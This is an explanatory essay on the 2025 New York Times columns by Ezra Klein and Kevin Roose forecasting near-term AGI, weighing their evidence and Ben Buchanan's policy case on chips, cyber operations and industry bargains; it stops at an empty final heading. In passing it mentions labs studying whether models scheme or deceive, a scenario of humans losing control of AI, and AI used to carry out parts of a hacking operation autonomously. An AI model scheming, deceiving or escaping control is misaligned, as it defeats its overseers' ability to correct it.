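# The 2025 Newspaper Columns Saying AGI Was Near and Governments Were Unprepared

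## What was published in March 2025, and what "AGI" meant in it

In March 2025, Ezra Klein and Kevin Roose of The New York Times told readers that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably arrive within a few years and that governments had no plan for it. By AGI they meant, roughly, an AI system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can do. Klein is an opinion columnist who also hosts an interview podcast, *The Ezra Klein Show*. Roose writes a technology column from San Francisco. AI researchers and company executives had been making the same forecast for some time, but Klein and Roose brought it to a large general readership.

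Critics replied quickly. Some thought the technology was much further off than the columnists did. Others disliked the word "AGI" or the columnists' reliance on insiders, and some expected even very capable AI to change the economy slowly.

### The pieces in order

The argument had been building over the winter. In December 2024 Casey Newton, who hosts the podcast *Hard Fork* with Roose, published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in his technology newsletter, Platformer. He had just attended the Curve, a conference in Berkeley, and was struck by the distance between people who criticize AI from outside the industry and people who work on it and worry about it. Newton described one camp that believes AI "is fake and sucks" and another that believes it is "real and dangerous", and put himself in the second. Several critics rejected this way of sorting them. As evidence he cited ChatGPT's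 300 million weekly users, the industry's plan to spend $250 billion on AI infrastructure in the following year, and uses ranging from detecting scams to hearing tuberculosis in a patient's voice. He gave no date for AGI, and wrote that nobody knew for sure whether the current kind of model would reach superintelligence.

That same month Shakeel Hashim, whose organization funds reporting on AI, argued in Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism, that AGI might be the most consequential story of the age and that newsrooms should staff it accordingly. The election forecaster Nate Silver criticized the American left in "It's time to come to grips with AI", a post that *The Silver Bulletin Year in Review* dates to 27 January 2025. He described the left as "totally out to lunch" on the subject and noted that Senator Bernie Sanders had tweeted about AI only once, and in passing.

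Klein released his interview with Ben Buchanan, the Biden White House's special adviser on AI until January, on 4 March. In the episode description, The New York Times' *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, Klein said he invited Buchanan because Buchanan had no connection to an AI lab and had spent years at the center of federal AI policy. He also disclosed that Buchanan had approached him, as had many others who wanted to convey their urgency. Klein had changed his position since two years earlier, when, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalled in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, he had called much of what language models wrote "surprisingly hollow". Three days after the episode came out, Klein and the economist Tyler Cowen discussed how the federal government might prepare for AGI in Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025).

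Roose's column followed on 14 March. The Times gave it two headlines, "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready." and "Why I'm Feeling the A.G.I.", and licensed it to other papers. The Oman Observer ran it as *AI will soon be smarter than humans*. The column opens with eight statements in a row that begin "I believe". In *We need to talk about how good A.I. is getting*, Roose (2022) had already urged the public to take the technology's potential and risks seriously, although in the 2025 column he admits that he used to scoff at the grander predictions.

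Another Times columnist, Thomas Friedman, called on Washington and Beijing to cooperate on the risks of AGI on 25 March, after a trip to China. He compared the task to Soviet-American nuclear arms control, according to Xiao (2025), in *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?*. By early April Joshua Rothman, a staff writer at The New Yorker, had published an essay, "Are We Taking AI Seriously Enough?" Discussing it on the magazine's radio program, in WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*, Rothman declined to pick a date. He could imagine self-improving AI arriving in a year or two, or the technology taking long enough for the law to catch up. Either way, he thought teachers, parents and writers should start saying what they did and did not want from it.

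On 15 May 2025 The New York Times published *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse*, in which the conservative columnist Ross Douthat spoke with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who runs the A.I. Futures Project. According to the program notes, Kokotajlo had left OpenAI after losing confidence in the company's commitment to safety. He and his collaborators had written "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply within two years and humanity then either keeps control of AI systems or loses it.

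### What was supposed to arrive, and when

Buchanan told Klein that the "canonical" definition of AGI was "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do". Roose's wording is nearly identical. The description of Klein's episode is more demanding, requiring the system to "beat" humans at almost any cognitive task. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025), which summarized the debate for journalists that April, dropped the "almost" and referred to matching or exceeding humans at any cognitive task.

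These differences matter for checking the forecast. A system that does most office work about as well as an average employee would meet Buchanan's definition on a generous reading but not the one in the episode description. None of the wordings specifies which human is the standard (a typical adult, say, or the best specialist in the field), how reliable the system must be, or how large an exception "almost" allows. The restriction to *cognitive* tasks does exclude robots and manual labor. Outside this small circle, people used the term even more loosely. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, found definitions that ranged from human-level intelligence to the creation of a new form of life.

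The related term "transformative AI" avoids some of this trouble because it means AI with very large effects on the economy and state power, whether or not it meets anyone's definition of AGI. Buchanan used both terms, speaking at one point of what would follow from "A.G.I. or transformative A.I.", and Klein hedged similarly in his description of the episode with the phrase "something like AGI". *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, published in Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, reported Buchanan's forecast in terms of transformative AI.

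So the writers and their guests were predicting somewhat different things on different schedules:

| Forecaster | Predicted event | Expected date | Where stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein's informants | A system that beats humans at almost any cognitive task | A couple of years, during Trump's term (which ends in January 2029) | The New York Times |
| Buchanan | Transformative AI | Before the end of the decade | Understanding AI |
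| Roose | One or more companies *claim* to have built AGI | Probably 2026 or 2027, possibly 2025 | Oman Observer |
| Kokotajlo | An "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development | Within about two years of May 2025 | Douthat (2025), in *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* |

The dated prediction in Roose's column is about what companies will announce. He expected people to argue about whether the announced system was "real" AGI, but thought those arguments mostly would not matter, because humans would have lost their monopoly on human-level intelligence either way. Later in the column, he describes AGI arriving in 2036 "rather than 2026" as the case in which he is wrong, so he evidently expected AGI itself on about the same schedule as the announcements.

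Klein's position also varies slightly between passages. The description attributes the forecast to other people ("That's what people tell me"). But in a part of the conversation that Marcus quotes, Klein said in his own voice that perhaps the most transformative technology in history "is landing in a two- to three-year time frame".

### Short timelines, scaling and reasoning models

People in the field call the belief that AGI will probably exist within a few years, or at most this decade, "short timelines." Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in 2024, told Roose that this view had become "a near-consensus" over the previous year or two. The best-known statement of it before 2025 was *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial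 General Intelligence* recounts that he thought AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027. The term covers a wide range of dates, so someone who expects AGI in late 2029 has short timelines by Brundage's usage but would still think Klein's informants expect it too soon.

Much of the confidence came from scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power to improve them. For several years the gains had been regular enough for researchers to plot them and extrapolate. By the winter of 2024–25 there was some doubt that this trend would continue. Newton listed diminishing returns among the skeptics' main claims in December, and Marcus found GPT-4.5, a large and expensive model that OpenAI released five days before Klein's episode, disappointing.

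With the arrival of reasoning models, even people who thought that scaling was running out could have a different reason to expect AGI soon. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and the training strengthens the habits that led to correct answers. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Roose's example was AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems in mathematics. GPT-4o, a standard OpenAI model, scored 9 percent, and o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released several months later, scored 74 percent. The improvement was very large and quick, but it came on the kind of task that best suits the method, so it is weaker evidence about the open-ended work that "almost any cognitive task" would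 have to include.

### The early months of 2025

One of those reasoning models, R1, came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released it on 20 January, the day Donald Trump took office. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it "at least non-crazy" to call R1 the more important event. In *AI #100*, Zvi (2025) also recorded the week's other AI news: a flurry of executive orders from the new administration, and Stargate, a private plan that its backers claimed would invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. R1 ran efficiently and relied on older Nvidia chips, so investors wondered whether the world would need as many new chips as they had assumed. Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in a day, which the host of the WNYC Studios radio program described as the largest one-day loss in stock market history. The release also raised the question in Washington of how well American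 export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, were working.

In February OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web for several minutes and then writes a long report with citations. It impressed Klein, who compared its reports favorably with those human research teams had produced for him.

Later that month, at an international AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The speech puzzled people who shared Buchanan's expectations. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Klein's interview, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, read Vance as believing that AI would be extremely powerful yet needed no safety measures. Klein and Roose were therefore writing for readers whose government had just announced, in effect, that it meant to develop AI faster.

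### Mostly one newspaper

Klein, Roose, Friedman and Douthat all write for the Times. Maureen Dowd, another Times columnist, raised a related alarm later in the year in *If you're not worried about AI, time to take another look* (Dowd, 2025), which was more concerned with human extinction than with the date of AGI. Of the four journalists whom Columbia Journalism Review grouped together in April, two worked at the Times, a third, Newton, hosted a podcast with one of them, and only Rothman was clearly unconnected to the paper. The critic Max Read told the magazine that the Times had been "a huge driver" of the latest round of AI hype. He said other papers of its standing had taken a similar attitude, but he named no columnists.

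The Washington Post, the Financial Times, The Guardian and The Times of London seem not to have published a comparable run of staff columns in 2025. The Minnesota Star Tribune published *You're not ready for the AI revolution* (Bratrud, 2025) in May, but as a guest commentary. An opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) took up the theme the following February, with an emphasis on lost jobs, and referred readers to Roose's podcast for an explanation. Writers at The New York Times did not all agree either. Its August newsletter *We're already living in the post-A.I. future* (Wallace-Wells, 2025) carried the subheading that AI "may change the world, but it probably won't remake it".

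Several of the writers were colleagues at one paper, and some of them were talking to the same people in San Francisco and Washington, so their agreement is weaker corroboration than agreement among the same number of writers at rival papers would be.

### A columnist, a reporter and a host

The Times, like most large American newspapers, keeps its opinion department separate from its newsroom. Klein's piece has a web address under "opinion" and Roose's has one under "technology", as cited in a report by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies. An opinion columnist may argue one side, provided the facts are right. Readers can reasonably expect a technology columnist on the news side, whose judgments rest on reporting, to also give some account of the contrary evidence and of what the sources stand to gain. Roose did so briefly, conceding that AI executives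 profit from hype, mentioning that some experts doubted AGI was imminent, and disclosing that the Times was suing OpenAI and Microsoft.

An interview host has a different job, because listeners depend on the host to raise objections they cannot raise themselves. Klein opened the episode with an essay in his own voice, which was opinion and needed no rebuttal, and then interviewed Buchanan, who already shared its premise. A commenter on Read's newsletter that week noticed that Klein pressed Buchanan "pretty hard" on why the Biden administration had not planned for the social disruption. But Marcus complained that almost none of the arguments against AGI being so close came up.

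Douthat kept the two roles further apart. He interviewed Kokotajlo on the podcast, then wrote in a newsletter about how much of the forecast he accepted. He gave three reasons for taking it seriously, including that bold predictions about AI had lately been more accurate than cautious ones. He also told readers that he was not about to move his family to a bunker in Alaska, and that Kokotajlo himself expected reality to differ from the forecast.

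## The columnists' case

Klein's and Roose's versions of the case differ in detail but fit together well enough to state as one argument.

The columnists argued, roughly, that AI systems already outperform most people at some kinds of difficult mental work, and that anyone who uses them regularly can see them improving. Many of the people building AI, who have access to newer models than the public does, expect systems that can do almost all such work within a few years. The columnists said that some eminent researchers and a former White House official, who have no AI product to sell, expect much the same. They argued that such systems would create enormous wealth and shift military power toward whoever controlled them, that governments have no realistic plan for this, and that people who dismiss the prospect as hype make everyone else feel safer than they are. Roose compared the situation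 to social media, recalling that by the time the public recognized the risks of Facebook and Twitter, the companies were too entrenched to change.

### Four claims that can come apart

The argument combines four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | What would show that it is true | What the columnists offered |
|---|---|---|
| A company will announce AGI | A public statement | The companies' stated goals and their executives' forecasts |
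| A system that fits the definition will exist | Good performance across nearly all kinds of cognitive work | Testimony, test scores, and the columnists' own use of AI tools |
| Such a system will transform society | Large effects on output, jobs or military strength | The sums that companies and governments are spending, and reports from programmers and startups |
| Institutions are unready | A lack of workable plans | Buchanan's answers to Klein, and Roose's own observation |

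A company might announce AGI before building it. Read noted that OpenAI could legally end its partnership with Microsoft once it had developed AGI, which gave it a reason to make the announcement early. Anthropic, on the other hand, could build a system that fits the definition and call it something else, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term. AI could also change the economy a great deal without meeting anyone's definition of AGI. Roose thought that institutions were unprepared even for the AI systems that already existed in March 2025.

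Roose's view that arguments over "real" AGI mostly won't matter has a sensible version. An employer deciding whether to hire a junior analyst needs to know whether a model can do the analyst's work, not whether it meets a definition of AGI.

Without an agreed definition of AGI, readers can clearly check only whether the announcement happens, which is the part of the forecast from which they learn the least about the technology. The definition also affects the economic claim, because "almost any cognitive task" covers both a system that can do 95 percent of the tasks in an occupation and one that can do all of them. In the first case, employers still need people for the other 5 percent, and those people may become more productive and better paid, while in the second, employers may not need anyone in that occupation.

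### The witnesses

Roose was most disoriented by the fact that the people closest to the technology seemed the most worried about how fast it was improving. In the column that the Oman Observer reprinted, he wrote that when he covered social media in 2010, nobody inside Twitter, Foursquare or Pinterest was warning that their apps could cause chaos, and Mark Zuckerberg wasn't testing whether Facebook could help someone make a biological weapon. The leading AI companies do look for such dangers, and they study whether their models scheme or deceive.

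The implied reasoning is that a company interested only in sales would not publicize its product's dangers, so the warnings are probably sincere. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but warning that a product may be dangerously powerful also promotes it as powerful.

Roose quoted three chief executives, and their statements differ a good deal:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view", which contains no date at all.
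- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said AGI was probably "three to five years away", or somewhere between 2028 and 2030.
- Amodei told Roose in February that within a year or two there would be a very large number of AI systems "much smarter than humans at almost everything".

Of the three predictions, Amodei's gives the earliest date and requires the most capable system, since a system could match people at almost everything without being much smarter than they are. It is also the only one that clearly fits Roose's expectation of 2026 or 2027.

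Roose then asked readers to set aside everyone who works at an AI company or has a stake in the outcome. That left Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the world's most influential AI researchers, and Buchanan, along with economists, mathematicians and national security officials whom he did not name. He wrote that they were "saying similar things" but gave no dates for any of them. Buchanan's deadline for transformative AI was the end of the decade, two or three years after Roose's date of 2026 or 2027. Their views support taking short timelines seriously, which is what Roose asked of readers in that passage, but they give much weaker support to his specific date.

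Klein relied even more heavily on testimony. He said that for a couple of months "person after person" from AI labs and government had come to tell him that AGI was about to happen. According to Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We’re Not Ready)*, he said experts had previously thought it was five to fifteen years away. Later in the conversation, he himself put it at two to three years.

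A forecast that shortens from ten years to three is more informative than one that was always short, because the forecaster has presumably seen something new. Hassabis's forecast had shortened by about that much, since he had still spoken of ten years in the autumn of 2024. Amodei's had not. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted him as saying in 2023 that something like human-level AI could be "two or three years" off, though he was then describing a lower bar, a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person even after an hour of conversation.

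The people who approached Klein separately may have been persuaded by the same evidence. Lab employees, the researchers who follow their work and the officials who talk to both had all watched the same reasoning models come out over the same few months. If those models changed their minds, treating their testimony and the models' test scores as separate evidence partly counts the same thing twice. Klein's and Roose's pieces also overlap. Roose named Klein's guest as one of his independent experts and quoted Klein's opinion of Deep Research as a sign of progress.

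The informants may still have been right. Karpf, a scholar of media and politics who doubted the forecast, acknowledged that Klein's sources were insiders with information he didn't have, and that they believed what they told Klein. Like Karpf, Klein's listeners could weigh the informants' sincerity and incentives but couldn't examine whatever the informants had seen.

### What the mathematics scores measure

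Test scores are easier for outsiders to examine. Roose's main example was the jump from GPT-4o's 9 percent to o1's 74 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the exam as a qualifier for the USA Math Olympiad. The 2024 set has 30 problems, according to Codesota's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination 2024*, which collects models' results, so GPT-4o solved about three and o1 about twenty-two.

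With only 30 problems, a score of 74 percent has a standard error of about eight percentage points. A difference of five or ten points between two models could therefore be luck, but a difference of 65 points is far too large for that.

OpenAI also said that o1's result would place it among the top 500 students in the United States on this exam. That is much better than a typical adult could do, but well short of the best mathematicians.

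*OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article on the release of o1, reports that the model also outscored PhD-level experts on a test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics. Roose could have strengthened his case with this result, because it shows the same model doing well in several subjects besides mathematics.

o1 did not do better at everything, though. When OpenAI asked people to compare answers from GPT-4o and a preview version of o1, they preferred the preview on coding, data analysis and mathematics, but GPT-4o on personal writing. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on abstract visual puzzles, gave o1 the same test as earlier models, and it scored only modestly. The foundation asked what could explain the "massive difference" between these scores and the model's results on AIME and other benchmarks. These were early results for a new kind of model, but they mattered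 to anyone reading Roose in March 2025, because AGI would have to do well across a wide range of tasks.

Each AIME problem is a short, complete statement with one correct answer, a whole number from 0 to 999. A model could score 100 percent and still be bad at working out what a problem is, asking a colleague for missing information, and noticing halfway through that the client wanted something else, because the exam tests none of these skills.

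OpenAI later reported AIME 2024 scores between about 87 and 99 percent for five of its models. Those models could use tools, so their scores are not strictly comparable with o1's 74 percent, but they left little room for improvement on the exam. This supports another of Roose's observations, that general-purpose models had become so good at complex problems that researchers needed to write harder tests. It also means that AIME can no longer help anyone judge how much further AI has to go.

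Roose's other mathematical evidence was that "specialized models" had earned medal-level scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The olympiad is a harder contest, and competitors have to write out full arguments, so guessing the right number isn't enough. For AGI, however, it matters that the models were specialized. A system that can only do mathematics shows that computers can reach a high level in mathematics, as chess programs did in chess decades ago, but not that one system is becoming good at nearly everything.

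Later in 2025, OpenAI produced more relevant evidence, of a kind Roose did not have when he wrote his column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, a general-purpose reasoning model worked on olympiad problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools, and wrote its solutions in ordinary language. Former olympiad medalists graded them anonymously. The Decoder contrasts this model with AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind had built specifically for mathematics.

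He opened the column with a broader claim, that AI had started surpassing humans in domains including mathematics, coding and medical diagnosis. His mathematical evidence shows the models performing at about the level of very strong high school students, who are better at competition problems than almost everyone else but are not research mathematicians. Whether it supports his claim depends on which humans he meant. The column offers no evidence about medical diagnosis.

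### Code at young companies

On coding, Roose cited Jared Friedman, a partner at Y Combinator, which invests in and coaches groups of startups. Friedman said that a quarter of the current group were using AI to write nearly all their code. A year earlier, he said, those founders would have built their product from scratch, "but now 95% of it is built by an AI".

The figure of 95 percent AI-written code applies only to the quarter of Y Combinator companies that relied on AI the most. These companies were also unusual. LeadDev's *95% AI-written code?* (2025) reported that around 80 percent of the group were building some form of AI product, so their founders were probably keener on AI tools than most. New companies also have no old software to maintain and few customers to upset when something breaks.

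The 95 percent figure is the share of the code that AI produced, which differs from the share of the engineers' work. Martin Reynolds, an executive at the software company Harness, told LeadDev that the claim left out the time engineers spend reviewing and debugging what the AI has written. Hugo Farinha, who co-founded a testing company, thought engineers were most valuable when deciding how a system should fit together and making it fast and secure. If an engineer spends 30 percent of the week writing code and AI takes over 95 percent of the writing, it removes about 28 percent of the week's work, and checking the AI's code adds some of that back.

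Y Combinator's partners are not neutral either, because they profit when startups can do more with less money. Garry Tan, the firm's chief executive, told CNBC that founders no longer needed "a team of 50 or 100 engineers".

Even so, I would keep this example in the column. It is the only figure there about how people in a particular occupation do their jobs, and software engineers similarly told Roose that AI did most of the actual coding and that they felt more and more like supervisors. The example is fairly weak evidence that AGI will exist by 2027, but better evidence that AI can reorganize an occupation without being AGI.

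### Klein's report on the Constitution

Klein had also used AI for work that people are paid to do. He had asked Deep Research for a report on the tension between the constitutional system that James Madison helped design and today's polarized, nationalized parties. He told Buchanan that within minutes it produced something "at least the median" of what teams he had worked with on the subject could produce within days.

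Klein was well placed to judge the report because he knew the subject and what human researchers had given him on it. Comparing the report with their work is also closer to real employment than an exam is. But this is one person's opinion of one report, and he knew that a machine had written it. A great deal of good writing on the subject was also already online for a search tool to find.

A report can also look better than it is. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Read quoted, thought that people were "wowed by the 'report' format" and underestimated how hard it is to check the facts in ten pages. To compare Deep Research properly with a research team, someone would have to count the errors in many reports from each, ideally without knowing which reports came from which. Klein didn't claim to have done that. He also chose the question and judged the answer himself, and a system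 that could do almost any cognitive task would have to do both.

Roose used AI to prepare for interviews, summarize research papers and build small apps for administrative chores, though not to write his columns. He doubted that anyone who regularly used these systems for serious work could think they had hit a plateau. Read disliked the talk of AGI and thought progress was slowing, but he agreed that AI output had become much more reliable since 2022.

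The columnists therefore had good evidence that AI had improved a lot. But reaching AGI by 2027 required the improvement to continue at a similar pace and extend to work that is harder to test. Roose admitted that it might not, because energy or chips could run short, or existing designs and training methods could need further breakthroughs.

### From a capable system to a changed society

Roose expected powerful AI to generate trillions of dollars over the next decade and to tilt the balance of power toward the countries that controlled it. He wrote that most governments and big corporations already considered this obvious, and cited their enormous spending as evidence. The spending shows that they took the possibility seriously, and it may help the forecast come true by paying for larger models. But investors can all be wrong at once, and companies still have to earn back what they spend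 on data centers. Neither columnist pointed to a change in national output or employment. Marcus complained that the episode ignored an admission by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that AI had so far had minimal effect on GDP.

Klein was more cautious. He saw "a good chance" that people looking back on this era would decide that AI had been "the thing that matters". He was most definite about jobs, telling Buchanan that if AI turned out to be "half as big" as Buchanan seemed to think, it would be "the single most disruptive thing to hit labor markets ever", because it would arrive so quickly.

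This argument is better than a simple prediction of mass unemployment because it stresses speed. Workers and schools can adapt to a large change over forty years much more easily than to the same change over four. But the argument holds only if employers adopt the technology about as quickly as the labs develop it, and Klein gave no evidence that they would.

### The missing plan

The claim that institutions were unready is the best supported of the four, mostly by Buchanan. In an exchange that a LessWrong user excerpted in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, Klein complained that people described the most transformative technology in history but gave vague answers when he asked what to do about it. Apart from export controls on chips, he said, "nobody can quite explain what it is we need to do". Buchanan defended the controls and the AI Safety Institute the administration had set up.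 He also said it was consistent to see the technology coming "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028.

Buchanan is more reliable on the government's preparation than on when transformative AI would arrive, which he could only forecast, like everyone else. He was describing his own work when he said that the White House had laid a foundation and left later decisions to its successors, and he had no obvious reason to make that work sound less complete than it was. According to Marcus, Klein also thought it "slightly damning" that the Biden administration had not used Anthropic's model Claude for its memos. Marcus considered that a sensible precaution with confidential material.

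Roose went further and wrote that there was no realistic plan "at any level of government". The column doesn't examine any state, city or foreign government, so readers had to take his word for this. The claim is compatible with his statement that most governments already understood how much power AI would bring, because a government can spend heavily to get AI first and still have no idea what to do about the people AI puts out of work.

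Since this claim doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon, Roose could argue that preparation made sense even if he was a decade out.

### The charge against the skeptics

Roose also accused "hardened" skeptics of giving people a false sense of security. He defined them narrowly, as people who insist that AI progress is all smoke and mirrors and dismiss AGI as a delusional fantasy. Klein, without naming anyone, responded to similar skeptics when he told listeners that AI was neither "vaporware" nor another web3, the much-promoted plan to rebuild the internet around cryptocurrency.

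The evidence of improvement counts against skeptics of this kind, but much less against someone like Marcus, who expected AGI to arrive eventually and matter a great deal but disputed the date.

Neither columnist showed that skeptics were making people complacent. Marcus found it absurd to suggest that the idea of imminent AGI lacked powerful supporters, and named Elon Musk, then close to Trump, as one of them. Klein himself gave a different explanation for the lack of preparation: "it's not clear what it would mean to prepare."

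## The former officials' case

Klein and Roose were mostly passing on what other people had told them. Ben Buchanan had spent four years in the White House making policy on the expectation that AI would keep improving, and he was mainly interested in what governments would do with it. The New York Times's chapter list for Klein's episode with Buchanan allots about two minutes to AGI itself and more than twenty-two to the race with China.

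Buchanan left office in January 2025 and did not work for an AI lab when he spoke to Klein. He has since made the argument at greater length on two podcasts and in a Foreign Affairs essay with Tantum Collins, a former National Security Council official. Jake Sullivan, who was Joe Biden's national security adviser and backed Buchanan's work on chips, has made a related argument but is less certain about when AGI will arrive.

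### How firmly he put it

Buchanan told Klein that it was consistent to "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that a transformative technology was coming "pretty soon". In the passages Marcus quotes, Buchanan expected "profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities" from either AGI or transformative AI. A rival state with those capabilities would worry him whatever the system was called, so his case is only slightly weaker if critics reject the word AGI.

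The published quotations contain fewer hedges about the date. Buchanan did ask for "an intellectual humility", which Marcus read as a gentle correction of Klein's confidence about timing. Klein then emailed Marcus to suggest that Buchanan meant uncertainty about what the government should do. Klein's reading fits better, because Buchanan was explaining why he had no finished plan for 2027 or 2028. Elsewhere in The New York Times interview, Buchanan said the administration had been preparing for something "that was not going to arrive during our time in office", which rules out only the years before 2025.

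By late 2025, Buchanan was describing the date of AGI's arrival as an open question. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, the host, Jordan Schneider, asked him what students should write their doctorates on. He suggested studying how good AI would get and when, though he added that he saw no sign of progress slowing.

### Why he began with chips

In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a paper that described the gains from scaling mathematically, in what they called scaling laws. Buchanan told the podcast Practical AI that computing power, rather than data, tended to be the limiting factor. He made the same argument in Foreign Affairs in the summer of 2020, when people commonly called data the new oil.

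If he was right, governments had something they could control, because chips come from a small number of factories, whereas data and algorithms can be emailed across borders. Buchanan estimated that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 97 percent of the world's advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands and from firms in the United States and Japan. A few democracies acting together could therefore keep the best chips, and so the most capable AI, from China. The Biden administration introduced its export controls in 2022 and tightened them in 2023 and 2024.

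Marcus objected that such policies rest "almost entirely" on the assumption that AGI is close. Buchanan disagreed, telling ChinaTalk that officials had justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and that those reasons would hold without AGI. He is right that a government could restrict chips on those grounds alone. But in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, recorded in the summer of 2025, Sullivan acknowledged that large language models had changed officials' view of what they needed to control. If AI stopped improving, a government would still have reason to deny China some chips, but much less reason to seek the largest possible lead.

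Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Sullivan, thought the purpose of the controls had shifted. He said supporters had first wanted to keep chips out of advanced weapons, then to stop China from building frontier models, and lately just to let America run ten times as many AI workers as China. An ordinary Chinese person, he said, might conclude that Washington wanted to deny them an AI doctor. Sullivan replied that Washington didn't want that and that he didn't expect it to happen. He also said that Chinese technology companies have such deep ties to the military that nobody could enforce a rule allowing chips for civilian use but not military use. That is a good reason for a broad ban, but such a ban also affects hospitals and laboratories.

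### Hacking and intelligence

Buchanan's first two books were about hacking between states, and cyber operations are his most developed example. Many cyber operations begin with a flaw in a program that its makers haven't noticed. An attacker who finds the flaw can break in, then move through the network to spy or do damage, unless a defender finds and fixes it first. Few people are good at this work, so before AI a state's cyber strength depended largely on how many of them it could hire. Whoever had a model that finds flaws would depend less on hiring them.

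Buchanan traced the progress through two contests run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2016, machines could play a hacking game against each other but were far worse than the best humans. DARPA held another contest in 2024 and 2025, and he thought the results showed that machine learning could help find software flaws. By then Google was using an AI system called Big Sleep to find serious, previously unknown flaws. Anthropic had also reported that hackers it linked to China had used AI to carry out key parts of an operation autonomously. In the later Practical AI interview, he added that Anthropic had used a new model to find some 500 severe flaws in open-source software.

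He was cautiously optimistic that defenders would eventually gain more than attackers, because a company could run such a tool on its code before releasing it. But he expected a substantial transition first, since too few organizations follow even the security advice they already have. During that period, it matters a good deal which country has the better tool.

He offered less support for the argument about intelligence work. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) mentions the analysis of satellite imagery and intercepted communications, along with logistics and weapons design, but doesn't work through an example of any of these. Demonstrations support the cyber argument. It also doesn't need AGI, because a system that could only find software flaws would still change the balance between two hostile states.

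### The bargain with industry

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best argument for a lead in computing power was that it "buys us time", and that a country that wasted it would get "zero points". His essay with Collins is largely about how to use that time. It proposes a "grand bargain" between the American government and the AI companies. Private money had paid for much of AI's progress, they argued, but the companies now needed things that only the government could provide or make easier.

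Buchanan and Collins cited an estimate by Anthropic that AI in the United States would need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses. China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. The United States also relies on foreign-born researchers, who made up 70 percent of the top AI researchers based there, according to a Georgetown University study of research from 2010 to 2021.

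The companies also needed protection from spies. Buchanan had complained to Klein about loose security around AI at San Francisco house parties. In the essay, he and Collins worried most about the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it, although running it for many users still takes a lot of chips. Methods for training models with less computing power are also a target, and they are worth more to China than to anyone else because China is short of chips. Export controls therefore make the labs' secrets more valuable to steal. Buchanan and Collins wanted the government to warn companies about hacking attempts and help them vet foreign staff. They also wanted more foreign researchers to come but didn't discuss how much vetting those researchers would accept.

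In return, the companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI. Buchanan's example was the tank, which Britain and France invented during the First World War. Germany was the first to master it, and used it to sweep across Europe early in the Second. He feared that America would invent the most powerful AI but another country would work out how to fight with it. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* reached a similar view, that the United States perhaps had a narrow lead in the sprint for AGI but a much shakier position in several other contests, including military adoption.

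### Brakes and faster trains

Buchanan also argued that safety rules could help AI spread, drawing a comparison with the American railroads. Private companies built the railroads with huge investment and utopian promises, but he told Practical AI that the early years were "incredibly bloody". Many trains had no air brakes, cars came apart because of poor couplings, and the width of the track varied from line to line. Over several decades the companies and the government fixed these problems together, and trains became safer and faster.

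A driver who can stop a train can safely run it faster, and standard track let the same train cross the country. Safety measures that make AI models more reliable may well help in the same way, since a hospital or a bank will hesitate to use a system it can't trust. Sullivan (2026) argues in *The Tech High Ground* that officials and companies are slower to adopt a technology when they are unsure whether it is safe.

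Other rules, such as a requirement to delay a release for six months of tests, might prevent a disaster but don't make the model any more useful in the meantime. Buchanan and Collins accept this trade-off in one case. They write that if a single user could cause a catastrophe with AI, the government would have to consider sweeping regulation "even if that slows innovation". The railroads also had decades to learn from their accidents, and on Buchanan's own forecast there may not be that much time with AI.

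He defended one Biden-era rule as easy to follow rather than as an aid to speed. It required companies to give the government their safety test results, which one chief executive had estimated took about one employee-day a year. Donald Trump has since repealed the rule.

### Sullivan's planning assumption

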